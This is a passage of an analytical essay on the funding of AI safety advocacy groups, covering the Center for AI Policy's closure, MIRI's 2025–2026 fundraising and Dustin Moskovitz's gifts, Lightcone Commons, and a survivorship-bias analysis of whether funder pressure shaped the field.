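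Another reader, who worked in government relations, pointed to hostile press coverage that linked AI policy groups to their wealthy donors. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* had described such groups in 2023 as mostly connected to a "billionaire-backed" movement and named Moskovitz as a funder. This coverage could be part of what Open Philanthropy meant when it called lobbying sensitive. Green-Lowe thought the coverage had become much friendlier since then, partly because his staff had got to know the reporters.

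### Green-Lowe's case against informal evaluation

Green-Lowe complained about how the funders made their decisions at least as much as about the decisions themselves. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homeless services in about 30 counties. Applicants received a written scoring guide in advance. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and everyone could see the results. A program could estimate from its own figures whether it would keep its grant.

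Green-Lowe found no equivalent in AI safety. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria for its AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but it weighs them as a whole. He could match its email to only about three of the six criteria. At the Long-Term Future Fund, evaluators scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one time, but the fund did not tell applicants how to earn points. A senior director at the Brookings Institution told Green-Lowe that Open Philanthropy had also rejected the director's proposal for a communications project without explaining its decision in any detail.

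Green-Lowe also looked up the careers of the grantmakers at five AI safety funders and found none who had awarded grants at a conventional foundation. He argued that without written criteria, such grantmakers would tend to favor the kinds of people and projects they already knew, mostly researchers and research. He calculated that hiring a couple of people to write and explain formal criteria would cost Open Philanthropy about $600,000 a year, roughly half a percent of what it gave to AI governance.

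One grantmaker objected that advocates who knew the scoring rules would try to exploit them, for example by arranging hundreds of meetings with unimportant staff. Green-Lowe answered that funders could score the quality of meetings too, and could overrule the total score as long as they wrote down why.

Another possibility was to estimate how many "micro-dooms" a project would prevent, each being a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100. This would put lobbying and research on the same scale. The grantmaker who had suggested the idea to Green-Lowe later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgment. Green-Lowe thought even a guess to the nearest power of ten would be better than none.

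The comparison with homeless services is limited because a county can count occupied apartments within a year, while a lobbyist's contacts may prove useful only in a crisis that has not happened yet. A formal score might also have made no difference here, because Open Philanthropy would presumably have included political skill and results in Congress, where it already considered the center weak.

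Published criteria would have been more useful as an early warning. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have refused the job or changed the center's work to meet their standards. But the center had also benefited from informal decisions. Donors had promised $100,000 after a half-hour call, without using a scoring guide, and Green-Lowe relied on their money to pay his staff.

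### The center's own mistakes

The former employee began the post-mortem believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy. After several people who knew the funders said the center's own shortcomings had mattered more, the former employee came to give those shortcomings more weight.

The center's worst mistake was probably hiring too quickly. Some employees had jobs that did not suit them, and the center lacked some skills, including technical expertise. A reorganization solved only part of the problem. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue the center's mission, and two founding members left early. The author did not blame funders for counting this against the center.

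This admission is credible because it goes against both the author's first opinion and the case the author wanted to make for advocacy. It also fits Open Philanthropy's doubts about the staff. However, the sources who changed the author's mind were anonymous, and anyone close to the funders might find more fault with the applicant. Those anonymous sources did not think the center had done more harm than good. As far as the author knew, every funder had at least briefly examined the center's application.

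The author still thought that funders held advocacy groups to an unreasonably high standard, mainly because they feared that a clumsy campaign could backfire. Open Philanthropy had not ruled out funding such groups. The author found one public grant, a significant contribution from Good Ventures to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger group that lobbies on a wide range of AI issues. According to Semafor, one of the group's founders first funded it himself. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that promotes AI issues and develops policy. That is about 50 percent more than the roughly $2 million that Green-Lowe said donors had spent on his center.

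### Why other groups survived with similar problems

Unlike MIRI, the center had almost no reserves. Lightcone had only slightly more when it made its own appeal for funds in late 2024, and it was spending almost twice as much as the center, but it could turn to the users of its website and the customers of its venue. Congressional staff used the center's services, but they were not going to pay for them.

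The center's payroll was too large for small gifts to help much. The $90,000 gift to PauseAI US could cover almost four months of that group's normal costs, but the same amount would have kept the center open for only 20 days.

Green-Lowe considered cutting staff but thought a smaller team could not do the job. Two lobbyists already had to cover all 535 members of Congress and some 250 committees and subcommittees, and he believed they needed support from policy experts, organizers and a communications director. When the center had tried to do without some of these roles, congressional offices asked questions it could not answer. But it had operated with five or fewer employees for most of its first year. If the center had halved its 2025 spending from January, $700,000 would have lasted until about November, long enough for it to receive any money SFF awarded that fall. By May, halving the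 budget would have gained only about five weeks.

The center's status as a 501(c)(4) lobbying group limited its pool of potential donors. Many foundations, workplace matching programs and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that people pay into before choosing recipients) cannot or will not give to such groups. The former employee estimated that this ruled out about 38 percent of American giving. The Long-Term Future Fund did not appear to have funded any 501(c)(4), and the Future of Life Institute rarely did.

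Some lobbying groups still found money. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, which started as a youth group and also lobbies for AI laws. Together, these grants would have paid for almost ten months of the center's work. Funders had enough money for a few lobbying groups that evaluators especially liked, but that group no longer included the center.

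The Center for AI Policy also had no former funder to give it an exit grant. When Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group related to the Action Fund, it gave the group enough money to operate for about another year. Open Philanthropy (2023) lists this exit grant at $1,866,559, more than the Center for AI Policy needed for a year. Green-Lowe's donors had made no such commitment, and he learned that they had lost interest only when he asked for their next donation.

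## December 2025 to late 2026: MIRI's fundraiser and the gifts from Dustin Moskovitz

MIRI began a public fundraiser in December 2025 with about $10 million in reserves. The Center for AI Policy had enough money for only five weeks when it appealed to the public in May 2025. MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, so it did not know whether donors would pay for a campaign to halt AI development.

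### The book and the 2026 budget

MIRI's main project in 2025 was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments can still prevent this. MIRI published a draft treaty on the book's website at the same time.

The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its endorsers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and a retired three-star general. Reviewers disagreed sharply. One complained that Yudkowsky's conclusions were the same as in 2008, even though AI now works in a completely different way from the systems he was writing about then.

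Millions of people watched interviews with the authors. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, and a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million by the end of 2025. Its median forecast for 2026 was $8 million, and it could spend more than $10 million if it grew quickly. Outreach accounted for $3.2 million of the forecast, operations for $2.6 million, and research, which included most of the work on governance, for $2.3 million. About two-thirds of the total was for staff.

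Reserves of $10 million would last MIRI 15 months if it spent $8 million a year. MIRI wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it set out to raise $6 million.

### A slow start and a late rush

SFF had agreed to match the first $1.6 million in donations dollar for dollar. MIRI counted the matching funds toward its target, which left $4.4 million for donors to provide.

By Christmas Eve, donors had given only $514,853, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Almost $1.1 million of SFF's matching money was still unclaimed with a week to go. Donors then gave another $1,287,584, including $582,427 on December 31. MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough to earn the full match. Checks in the mail, employers' matching gifts and other late payments brought the total to $1,802,437.

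The match probably encouraged some late donors. But Americans often give in the last days of December for tax reasons, so it is hard to say how much MIRI would have raised without the match.

About 350 people gave. The 155 who had donated to MIRI before gave 62 percent of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. MIRI's call for a halt had brought in new supporters, while some of the earlier donors had presumably started giving when MIRI did technical research.

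MIRI called this the strongest fundraiser in its history. That is true only if SFF's match is included, because the December 2017 campaign raised $2.5 million during a cryptocurrency boom. MIRI thought the fall in cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced donations.

MIRI raised $3.4 million including the match, about 57 percent of its target. The match aside, donors gave $1.8 million, which would cover less than three months of its 2026 budget. Although MIRI was well known and had a bestselling book, it could not come close to funding itself through small and medium-sized gifts.

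### A complaint about outputs and spending

Some readers of the appeal wanted more evidence before they gave. One asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for a concrete list of what MIRI had produced over the previous several years and what it had spent. The reader thought secrecy might be reasonable when MIRI asked large private donors for money, but that it was a poor way to raise money from the public. Even if some projects were too dangerous to describe, the reader argued, MIRI could at least report how many hours went into them and whether they were still running.

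A MIRI employee answered that MIRI lacked complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying every one at length, not because it feared spreading dangerous ideas. Each project had a small chance of success. Some donors were happy to fund such experiments, and the employee agreed that those who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.

The reader pointed out that many charities change course often and still explain their results to donors, and asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee, giving a personal opinion, considered the book and the Agent Foundations research clear successes. The employee also thought the research push that failed in 2020 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing, and that MIRI estimated its chances fairly accurately. But the employee could not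 offer comparisons that would help an outsider judge MIRI's next projects.

The answer was frank, but it gave donors little they could check. The employee called the book a clear success, while MIRI wrote in its appeal that the book's impact was still uncertain. The budget MIRI published with the appeal covered planned spending by department but did not show what earlier projects had cost. MIRI hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked, and the findings might eventually help donors too.

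Open Philanthropy had faced a similar problem when it reviewed MIRI's research in 2016. Professional grantmakers have to compare applicants and defend each choice to a colleague. In early 2026, two rich individuals decided to trust MIRI without having to do either.

### Almost $13 million from two people

In January 2026 an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, which was about $2.8 million short by MIRI's count at the time. Soon afterward, Moskovitz gave $10 million.

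Together with the fundraiser, these gifts came to $16.3 million:

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | 10.0 | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | 2.9 | 18% |
| About 350 fundraiser donors | 1.8 | 11% |
| SFF match | 1.6 | 10% |

Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors combined. His gift was larger than any single Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI and about two-thirds as large as all of those grants together.

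MIRI could have survived without Moskovitz's $10 million. Its reserves, the fundraiser and the anonymous gift added up to $16.3 million, slightly more than the two years of spending it wanted to hold. Moskovitz's gift raised the total to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at $8 million a year, or a little over two and a half at $10 million. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but it could now hire people and start ambitious projects with far less worry about paying for them.

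The gift also made Moskovitz about as important to MIRI's budget as Open Philanthropy had been. If MIRI spends $16 million over 2026 and 2027, his $10 million equals 62 percent of that. Open Philanthropy's payments in 2020 and 2021 covered about 60 percent of MIRI's spending. But MIRI's reserves are now large enough that it has no particular need to please Moskovitz until it wants another gift.

### Whether the adviser was involved

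MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name and mentioned neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. It did thank SFF for the matching grant, and in earlier years it had credited Open Philanthropy for grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Moskovitz therefore most likely made this gift personally, without a recommendation from Coefficient. The account the money came from is not public, and people often use a foundation or charitable fund for gifts they choose themselves.

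Tax law gave him no strong reason to avoid the foundation, since little of MIRI's work counts as lobbying.

Moskovitz is not known to have said publicly why he made the gift, and MIRI did not give a reason either. His other statements and grants support several explanations, none of them conclusively.

### Did Moskovitz change his mind?

Moskovitz may have come to agree with more of what MIRI says about AI. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length a statement he gave The New York Times on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic to promote safety, that "A.I. is moving too fast", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He was once a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board.

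This is a strong statement from an early investor, but a call for companies to slow down is much milder than MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt. It also came most of a year after the gift, and Moskovitz could have become more worried between January and November. In July, according to Smith, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The evidence is better that Moskovitz became more willing to be associated with groups like MIRI. In 2024 he stopped Good Ventures from funding efforts to build the rationality community, to which MIRI has always belonged. By mid-2026 he had given MIRI $10 million under his own name, contributed to SFF's grant to PauseAI, and offered about $5 million for a new funding platform run by Lightcone, one of the groups he had cut off.

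Moskovitz's gifts to MIRI may be less of a reversal than they appear. His main complaint in 2024 was that he kept finding out afterward that he had funded things he disliked. MIRI was unlikely to surprise him that way, because Yudkowsky and Soares had stated their position in the title of a bestselling book.

### Did he simply have broader tastes than his advisers?

Perhaps Moskovitz had been open to MIRI's campaign for some time, but his advisers had not. Coefficient's published strategy does not include a halt, and Moskovitz's known support for groups demanding one in 2026 went through other channels. On this reading, the absence of Open Philanthropy grants after MIRI changed its strategy reflected the staff's opinion more than the donor's.

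Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's staff had differed in the opposite direction in 2024, when the staff were more willing than he was to fund rationalists. In that year's discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawals, Moskovitz told Habryka that many people at Open Philanthropy agreed with Habryka rather than with him and wanted to keep working with Habryka. Moskovitz could still have been more willing than the staff to fund public advocacy, although nothing he wrote that year clearly shows it.

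Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers may also explain the direct gifts. If Moskovitz had already made up his mind about MIRI, he could save everyone involved time by giving to it himself.

### Or was he giving more to everyone?

Moskovitz and Tuna sharply increased their giving in 2026. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an almost sixfold increase from the original commitment of $175 million. Coefficient also halved the amount of good per dollar it required for global health funding. Berger told Smith that by late August Coefficient had spent more than twice as much across all causes as in all of 2025. Moskovitz confirmed on social media that budgets were surging in every category.

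Coefficient Giving explained that it expected far more money to be available later, both from Good Ventures and from other donors, though much of it depended on the price of some extremely volatile assets. If money will be plentiful in a few years, it makes sense to fund the best current projects now, before other donors do. Rapid progress in AI was another reason to hurry. Good Ventures had also long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient was deferring to it more.

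A donor who lowers his standards for every group will fund some he used to turn down, even if his opinion of them has not improved. $10 million was also only about 1 percent of what Good Ventures alone was expected to give for AI safety in 2026.

The dates fit this explanation poorly, though. Moskovitz made his gift early in the year, when Coefficient's commitment to GiveWell was probably still $175 million, and its chief executive was still cautious about AI giving in a March letter. Coefficient wrote in July that its expectations had changed a lot in a few months. Moskovitz may have decided to spend faster before his advisers did, but the public evidence for the surge comes mostly from after the gift.

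More money also explains the size of the gift better than the choice of recipient, since Moskovitz could have given another $10 million to any of Coefficient's existing grantees with much less controversy. A greater willingness to back such groups is the explanation that best fits his 2026 giving, because it also accounts for his offer to Lightcone's platform. He could have become more willing to back them without sharing MIRI's opinion about a halt.

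### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure launched a service through which large donors can find projects and share the cost of funding them. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, wrote that he expected funders to give $15–25 million in the first round and hoped for similar amounts every three months. He listed these tentative contributions:

| Funder | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
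| Jaan Tallinn | 10, if others gave 10 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about 5 |
| An anonymous donor | at least 3 |
| Another anonymous donor | at least 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about 2 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about 2 |
| Two smaller donors together | about 0.3 |

The other contributions add up to about $14.3 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, they would come to roughly $9.3 million, just short of it, so his gift could have decided whether another $10 million arrived. He was also considering giving $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

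The platform descends from SFF's S-process. Each donor ranks projects, or evaluators they trust, by priority. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose Tallinn, with $10 million, wanted a group to receive $100,000, and Moskovitz, with $5 million, wanted it to receive $150,000. Tallinn would pay about $67,000 of the first $100,000, and Moskovitz would pay the other $33,000 plus the last $50,000.

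As in the S-process, neither evaluators nor donors can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Groups do not have to be 501(c)(3)s, so lobbying organizations can apply. A few invited people can make fast grants from budgets that donors give them. For other grants, Habryka was aiming for a decision in about two months and hoped to cut this to a few weeks in 2027.

The arrangement may also suit Moskovitz in particular, because he wrote in 2024 that his attention was scarcer than his money. Habryka estimated that a donor who brought a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours. A donor who had to choose among unfamiliar evaluators might need ten hours, and one who wanted to pick organizations directly might need about 50.

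MIRI's allies had considerable influence over the platform. Yudkowsky, Soares and Habryka were three of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round. The others included Zvi Mowshowitz, who had served on SFF's Freedom Track, and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI. Habryka chose the evaluators himself, except for any brought in by donors, and Lightcone's staff rated every application from one to five stars before the evaluators saw it. One reader asked whether these ratings would influence where the money went. They might, although evaluators were free to ignore them and donors did not have to follow the evaluators.

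Lightcone could earn a useful income from the service. It charges 3 percent of each grant, and evaluators receive another 2 percent of what they direct. At $20 million a round and four rounds a year, the full 3 percent fee would bring in $2.4 million, more than the $2 million Habryka had asked the public for in late 2025. Lightcone would keep less than that, because the largest donors pay reduced fees and running the platform costs money. Through the fees, Moskovitz would be paying Lightcone again, two years after Good Ventures stopped supporting it.

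The funders on the list had only stated their intentions and could withdraw until the round closed. Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations around October 23, 2026, and donors would then have two months to pay. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about 62 percent of the tentative total, so the platform mainly gave applicants a new way to reach the field's two best-known donors rather than new donors.

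### The Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes

People who became rich through AI companies may give much more money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, plus $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That money belongs to the company, while donations will come from shares that the company, its founders, employees and early investors already held.

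Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's value at $1 trillion, which would make the 5 percent pledge alone worth about $50 billion, or about 50 times what Coefficient expected to direct to AI safety in 2026. Olson expected the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). Smith cites an estimate that the two companies would produce $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give close to $40 billion annually, though most of it would probably go to causes other than AI safety.

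So far, no gift from Anthropic's founders or the OpenAI Foundation to MIRI, PauseAI or ControlAI is publicly known. Some gifts may be undisclosed, since one of MIRI's large donors is anonymous and ControlAI does not name most of its supporters. By early December 2026 the shares had been on the market for only about two weeks, so it was too soon to expect many large gifts.

The people with AI fortunes who have clearly funded such groups are Tallinn and Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic. Both were rich before they invested, and neither is known to have sold Anthropic shares to pay for these grants.

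It is uncertain whether Anthropic's founders will follow them. A ban on superintelligence would reduce the value of the shares the founders plan to give away, and Nolan describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. But employees don't all have to agree with the founders, and one with a few million dollars to give could fund PauseAI US for years.

Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new giving. Berger denied that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation" and said nobody had much idea how large it would become, since Anthropic's donors were just a lot of individuals. If many of those donors rely on Coefficient, groups it does not recommend will get little of their money unless the groups find the donors themselves.

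Moskovitz and Tuna moved their own Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them, and the stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so groups that might want to apply to it do not know which organization to contact.

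## What the survival of these organizations can show about funder pressure

Most of the groups that pursued strategies the dominant funder did not favor were still operating in late 2026, and MIRI and PauseAI had much more money than a year earlier. This does not show that funder pressure was weak, because people mostly hear about the groups that survive, and a funder's preferences can affect a field without causing organizations to close.

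### Four effects of funder pressure

Funder pressure can close an organization, keep it small, change its message, or stop anyone from founding it.

A funder's refusal closes a group only if the group needs the money and nobody else provides it. Attributing the refusal to the group's strategy also requires showing that the funder would have paid for equally good work with a different strategy. A group's survival is evidence against closure of this kind only if the group needed the funder. The Future of Life Institute covers the gap between its income and its spending from funds that work like an endowment. Its survival is no evidence about funder pressure, because it would still be open whatever Coefficient Giving thought of its campaigns.

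A group can also survive for years on a fraction of what it could use. Detecting this would require comparing it with groups of similar quality whose strategies the funder liked. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, about 50 percent more than the total of Open Philanthropy's known grants to MIRI. The surviving groups other than ControlAI, whose budget is not public, need roughly $10 million a year in donations to maintain their recent spending, a little under 3 percent of what Coefficient directed to AI safety in 2025. But Epoch's data may be more valuable than another campaign, and it is impossible to tell from budgets alone whether a funder dislikes a group's strategy or has a low opinion of its work.

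A group may have survived by changing its message under pressure, so its survival may even be a sign that the pressure worked. The evidence would be a difference between what its staff say in private and in public, or between its statements before and after a grant. Such differences are common, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of CeSIA, a think tank that works on AI risk. Almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely with CeSIA's head are vaguer about it in public. About ten civil society groups once sent an international consultation a joint text that named no specific risk, although most had signed a call for "red lines" on AI. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then sent its own text instead.

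The groups that signed kept the text mild because they worried that officials might stop reading at the first mention of a risk they did not believe in, and nobody mentioned grants. An outsider who knew the signatories' private opinions and saw only the text could easily have blamed their funders for the mild wording.

A funder can also change a field's message without changing anyone's mind. If it supports people who already agree with it, and they hire others who agree, the field's views become more uniform even though everyone is sincere. One reader of the Center for AI Policy's post-mortem compared this to newspaper owners hiring journalists who share their views. Asking grantees whether they felt pressured would not reveal this effect.

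Funder pressure may have kept some organizations from being founded, and those would leave the least evidence. MIRI's existence doesn't show whether pressure deterred founders, because MIRI began in 2000 and the community around LessWrong had formed by the early 2010s, as Campos and Schiff describe. Open Philanthropy was not yet a large funder of AI safety. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy are more relevant because they all started in 2023 without Open Philanthropy's money. The AI Policy Network, another lobbying group, followed in early 2024, so pressure evidently did not stop everyone from founding such groups.

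Finding out whether funder pressure stopped others would require asking people who considered starting a group and gave up. Some capable people may lack a place to work. In a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026), a British lobbyist with five or six years of experience and good government contacts reported seeing only one or two suitable jobs in AI safety in six to twelve months of looking. One person's account is weak evidence, but a list of surviving organizations leaves out such cases.

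### An invented example of survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by its surviving members. Suppose 20 groups in a hypothetical field want to pursue a strategy the dominant funder dislikes, and five of them have money from another source, such as a rich founder or a loyal donor. If funder pressure is strong, only those five survive; if it is weak, ten others survive too.

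An observer knows of five famous survivors and wants to know how strong the pressure is. Bayes' rule says how much any piece of evidence should change the observer's opinion:

*odds that pressure is weak, after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if pressure is weak ÷ probability of the evidence if pressure is strong)*

There would be five survivors to become famous in either case, so both probabilities are 100 percent, their ratio is 1, and the observer's opinion should not change. The result is very different if someone lists all 20 groups in advance and then picks some at random. The last column assumes the observer began with even odds.

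| What the observer learns | Probability if pressure is strong | Probability if pressure is weak | Odds that pressure is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups, known because they survived, are open | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| One group picked at random is open | 25% | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Two groups picked at random are both open | 5.3% | 55.3% | 10.5 to 1 |
| Five groups picked at random are all open | 0.006% | 19.4% | 3,003 to 1 |

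Five surviving organizations can be overwhelming evidence about funder pressure or no evidence at all, depending on how the observer found them. The missing groups matter as much as the survivors. If the observer checked all 20 organizations and found only five still open, the pressure would have to be strong.

Counting closures can also mislead, because the count leaves out groups that were never founded. Suppose 20 groups might open, five of them with outside money. If strong pressure discourages the founders of the other 15, only five groups open and all of them survive, a survival rate of 100 percent. If pressure is weak, all 20 open and five later close, a survival rate of 75 percent. Someone who looked only at the groups that opened would wrongly conclude that pressure was weaker where survival was higher.

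In the example, survivors among the ten groups without outside money are the most informative, because even one would rule out strong pressure. The real survivors mostly resemble the five groups that had outside money. MIRI had its cryptocurrency donors, PauseAI had the Future of Life Institute, and Lightcone had Tallinn, several rich supporters and a venue to rent out. PauseAI US comes closest to an exception, but it could survive on gifts from individuals only because it was very small.

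The closure of the Center for AI Policy is evidence of strong funder pressure, but it is weaker evidence than a randomly chosen closure would be, because the center had weaknesses that could have closed it anyway. In the example, a randomly chosen closure multiplies the odds of strong pressure by three. If groups with weaknesses like the center's closed 90 percent of the time under strong pressure and 60 percent of the time under weak pressure (these numbers are also invented), its closure would multiply the odds by only 1.5, raising the probability of strong pressure from 50 percent to 60 percent.

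### Comparing the real groups

The table sets each group's earlier dependence on Open Philanthropy beside its reserves and the donors it found.

| Group | Dependence on Open Philanthropy | Runway when it needed donors | Replacement or main funder | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Just over half of spending, 2016–2021 | More than 4 years (end of 2021) | Cryptocurrency donors, then SFF and Moskovitz | Open, planning to grow |
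| Lightcone | About a third of 2022 funding | Under a month (late 2024) | Individuals, SFF, customers | Open |
| PauseAI | None | About 4 months (June 2026) | Future of Life Institute, then Tallinn and Moskovitz through SFF | Open, with much more money |
| PauseAI US | None | A few weeks (late 2024) | One large individual gift, then the Future of Life Institute | Open |
| PauseAI UK | None | About 3 months (summer 2026) | Small donors | Not publicly known |
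| ControlAI | None known | Not public | Mostly not public | Open |
| Center for AI Policy | None | 5 weeks (May 2025) | None | Closed in June 2025 |

How much a group disagreed with the dominant funder does not predict these outcomes well. Of the campaigning groups, the Center for AI Policy disagreed least with that funder about what the law should be, and it is the only one known to have closed.

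Past dependence on Open Philanthropy doesn't explain which organizations survived either, since both former grantees did, perhaps helped by what they had built with its money. Reserves mattered a great deal for MIRI but don't explain the other cases. When Lightcone appealed to the public, it had less time before its money ran out than the Center for AI Policy did, and roughly the same was true of PauseAI US.

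To understand why some groups survived, it is more useful to ask what they already had that could attract donors in an emergency than whether they found a replacement funder. Finding one fits every known outcome, but that is nearly the same as saying that groups with money stayed open. MIRI has had 4,872 contributors, including the Thiel Foundation, which gave $1.6 million, and Tallinn, who personally gave about the same. Lightcone had its readers and its venue, and PauseAI had volunteers who kept its costs low. The Center for AI Policy had only a few donors and a large payroll.

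A group's access to several kinds of donors, relative to its costs, therefore seems to predict survival better than its disagreement with the dominant funder does. But this pattern comes from seven cases, with only one known closure, the Center for AI Policy. If PauseAI UK also survived, a feature assigned to the groups by coin flips would have a 1 in 64 chance of separating the Center for AI Policy from the other six, so anyone who tries enough explanations will find one that fits by chance.

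### How much of the field works on advocacy

Individual cases show little about whether funder pressure keeps advocacy small across the field. For evidence about the field, critics usually cite three estimates, all by people who had worked at the Center for AI Policy.

Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) reports that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6. He used organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people mostly by job title, counting "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research, for example, and "communications director" as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organization did. He left out government employees, most professors, and everyone working on technical safety.

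Counting Epoch AI's 22 employees as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0, and adding the ten people at his own center as advocates would lower it to 3.1. When he allowed for researchers who spend some of their time meeting officials, he still got almost three to one. He did not publish the list of names because some organizations try to keep a low profile, so others cannot easily check how he classified people. Still, no plausible correction of this kind would bring the ratio close to one to one.

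The estimate for money is much less certain. A former employee of the center reviewed funders' public grant lists and concluded that less than 2 percent of reported AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, mainly lobbying by 501(c)(4)s. Because funders may not publish politically sensitive grants, the former employee raised the estimate and was 90 percent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5 percent, or about $20 million out of an assumed total of $800 million. The claim that advocacy gets less than 3 percent is based largely on that guess.

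The total also depends on what counts as advocacy. Adding everything MIRI spent in 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's marketing and communications would bring it to about $33 million, or 4 percent. Keyword searches can also miss grants. *Stop donating to AI safety research* found only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient's fund for transformative AI made in 2025, but its author had searched for the word "policy" and was mainly interested in 501(c)(4)s. A reader quickly named five more, each above $1 million, including grants to the Center for a New American Security and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

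Green-Lowe also examined the careers of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. To count as an advocacy expert, a person needed several years of political or government work that included trying to persuade others. He counted one clear expert as 1, five borderline cases as 0.5 each, and ten people with minor experience as 0.15 each, for a total of five. The equivalent total for researchers was 19, so he concluded that funders employed almost four times as many researchers as advocates.

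This ratio depends heavily on how the five borderline cases are classified, falling to about 2.2 if all are counted as advocates and rising to 8.6 if all are counted as researchers. The count includes jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. It leaves out SFF's anonymous evaluators, an important gap because SFF funds more controversial advocacy than most other funders. It also gives everyone equal weight, regardless of how much money they control.

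### Honest judgment or pressure

Green-Lowe suspects that the two ratios are connected, because grantmakers favor the kind of work they know. This bias would not quite be funder pressure, because it could arise even if every funder were small and none of them minded what grantees said.

He argues that the field has the wrong balance mainly by comparing researchers to support staff. A building crew of 1,000 can use a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two should not have one person survey while the other builds. In his view, governance research is useful mostly because it helps advocates, so there should be more advocates than researchers. The comparison assumes that research has influence only through advocates, but AI companies and government agencies sometimes adopt ideas directly from researchers, and some researchers later become officials.

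A grantmaker might fear that a campaign will backfire, but could also honestly doubt that it would change many minds. CeSIA's head cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. CeSIA's head takes this as a reason to have many more conversations, but a funder could just as reasonably decide to pay for something else.

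Some disagreements about merit arise because funders apply the standards of research to politics. A second paper with the same finding is worth much less than the first, so research funders learn to avoid duplication. But officials often take a proposal seriously only after they have heard it from several people who do not work together. A funder who rejects a fifth group as redundant because it has the same message as the other four may be making an honest mistake.

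Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an elite-led project that began with a technical problem, unlike the climate and animal welfare movements, which treated their causes as social problems early on. Because the field started among programmers and philosophers, it might have ended up with more researchers than campaigners under any funder. Its training also favored research. The former employee counted more than ten fellowships for AI safety researchers and none that prepared people to go directly into advocacy. Funders can then truthfully report that they see few strong applications from advocates, although the shortage is partly a result of what they funded earlier.

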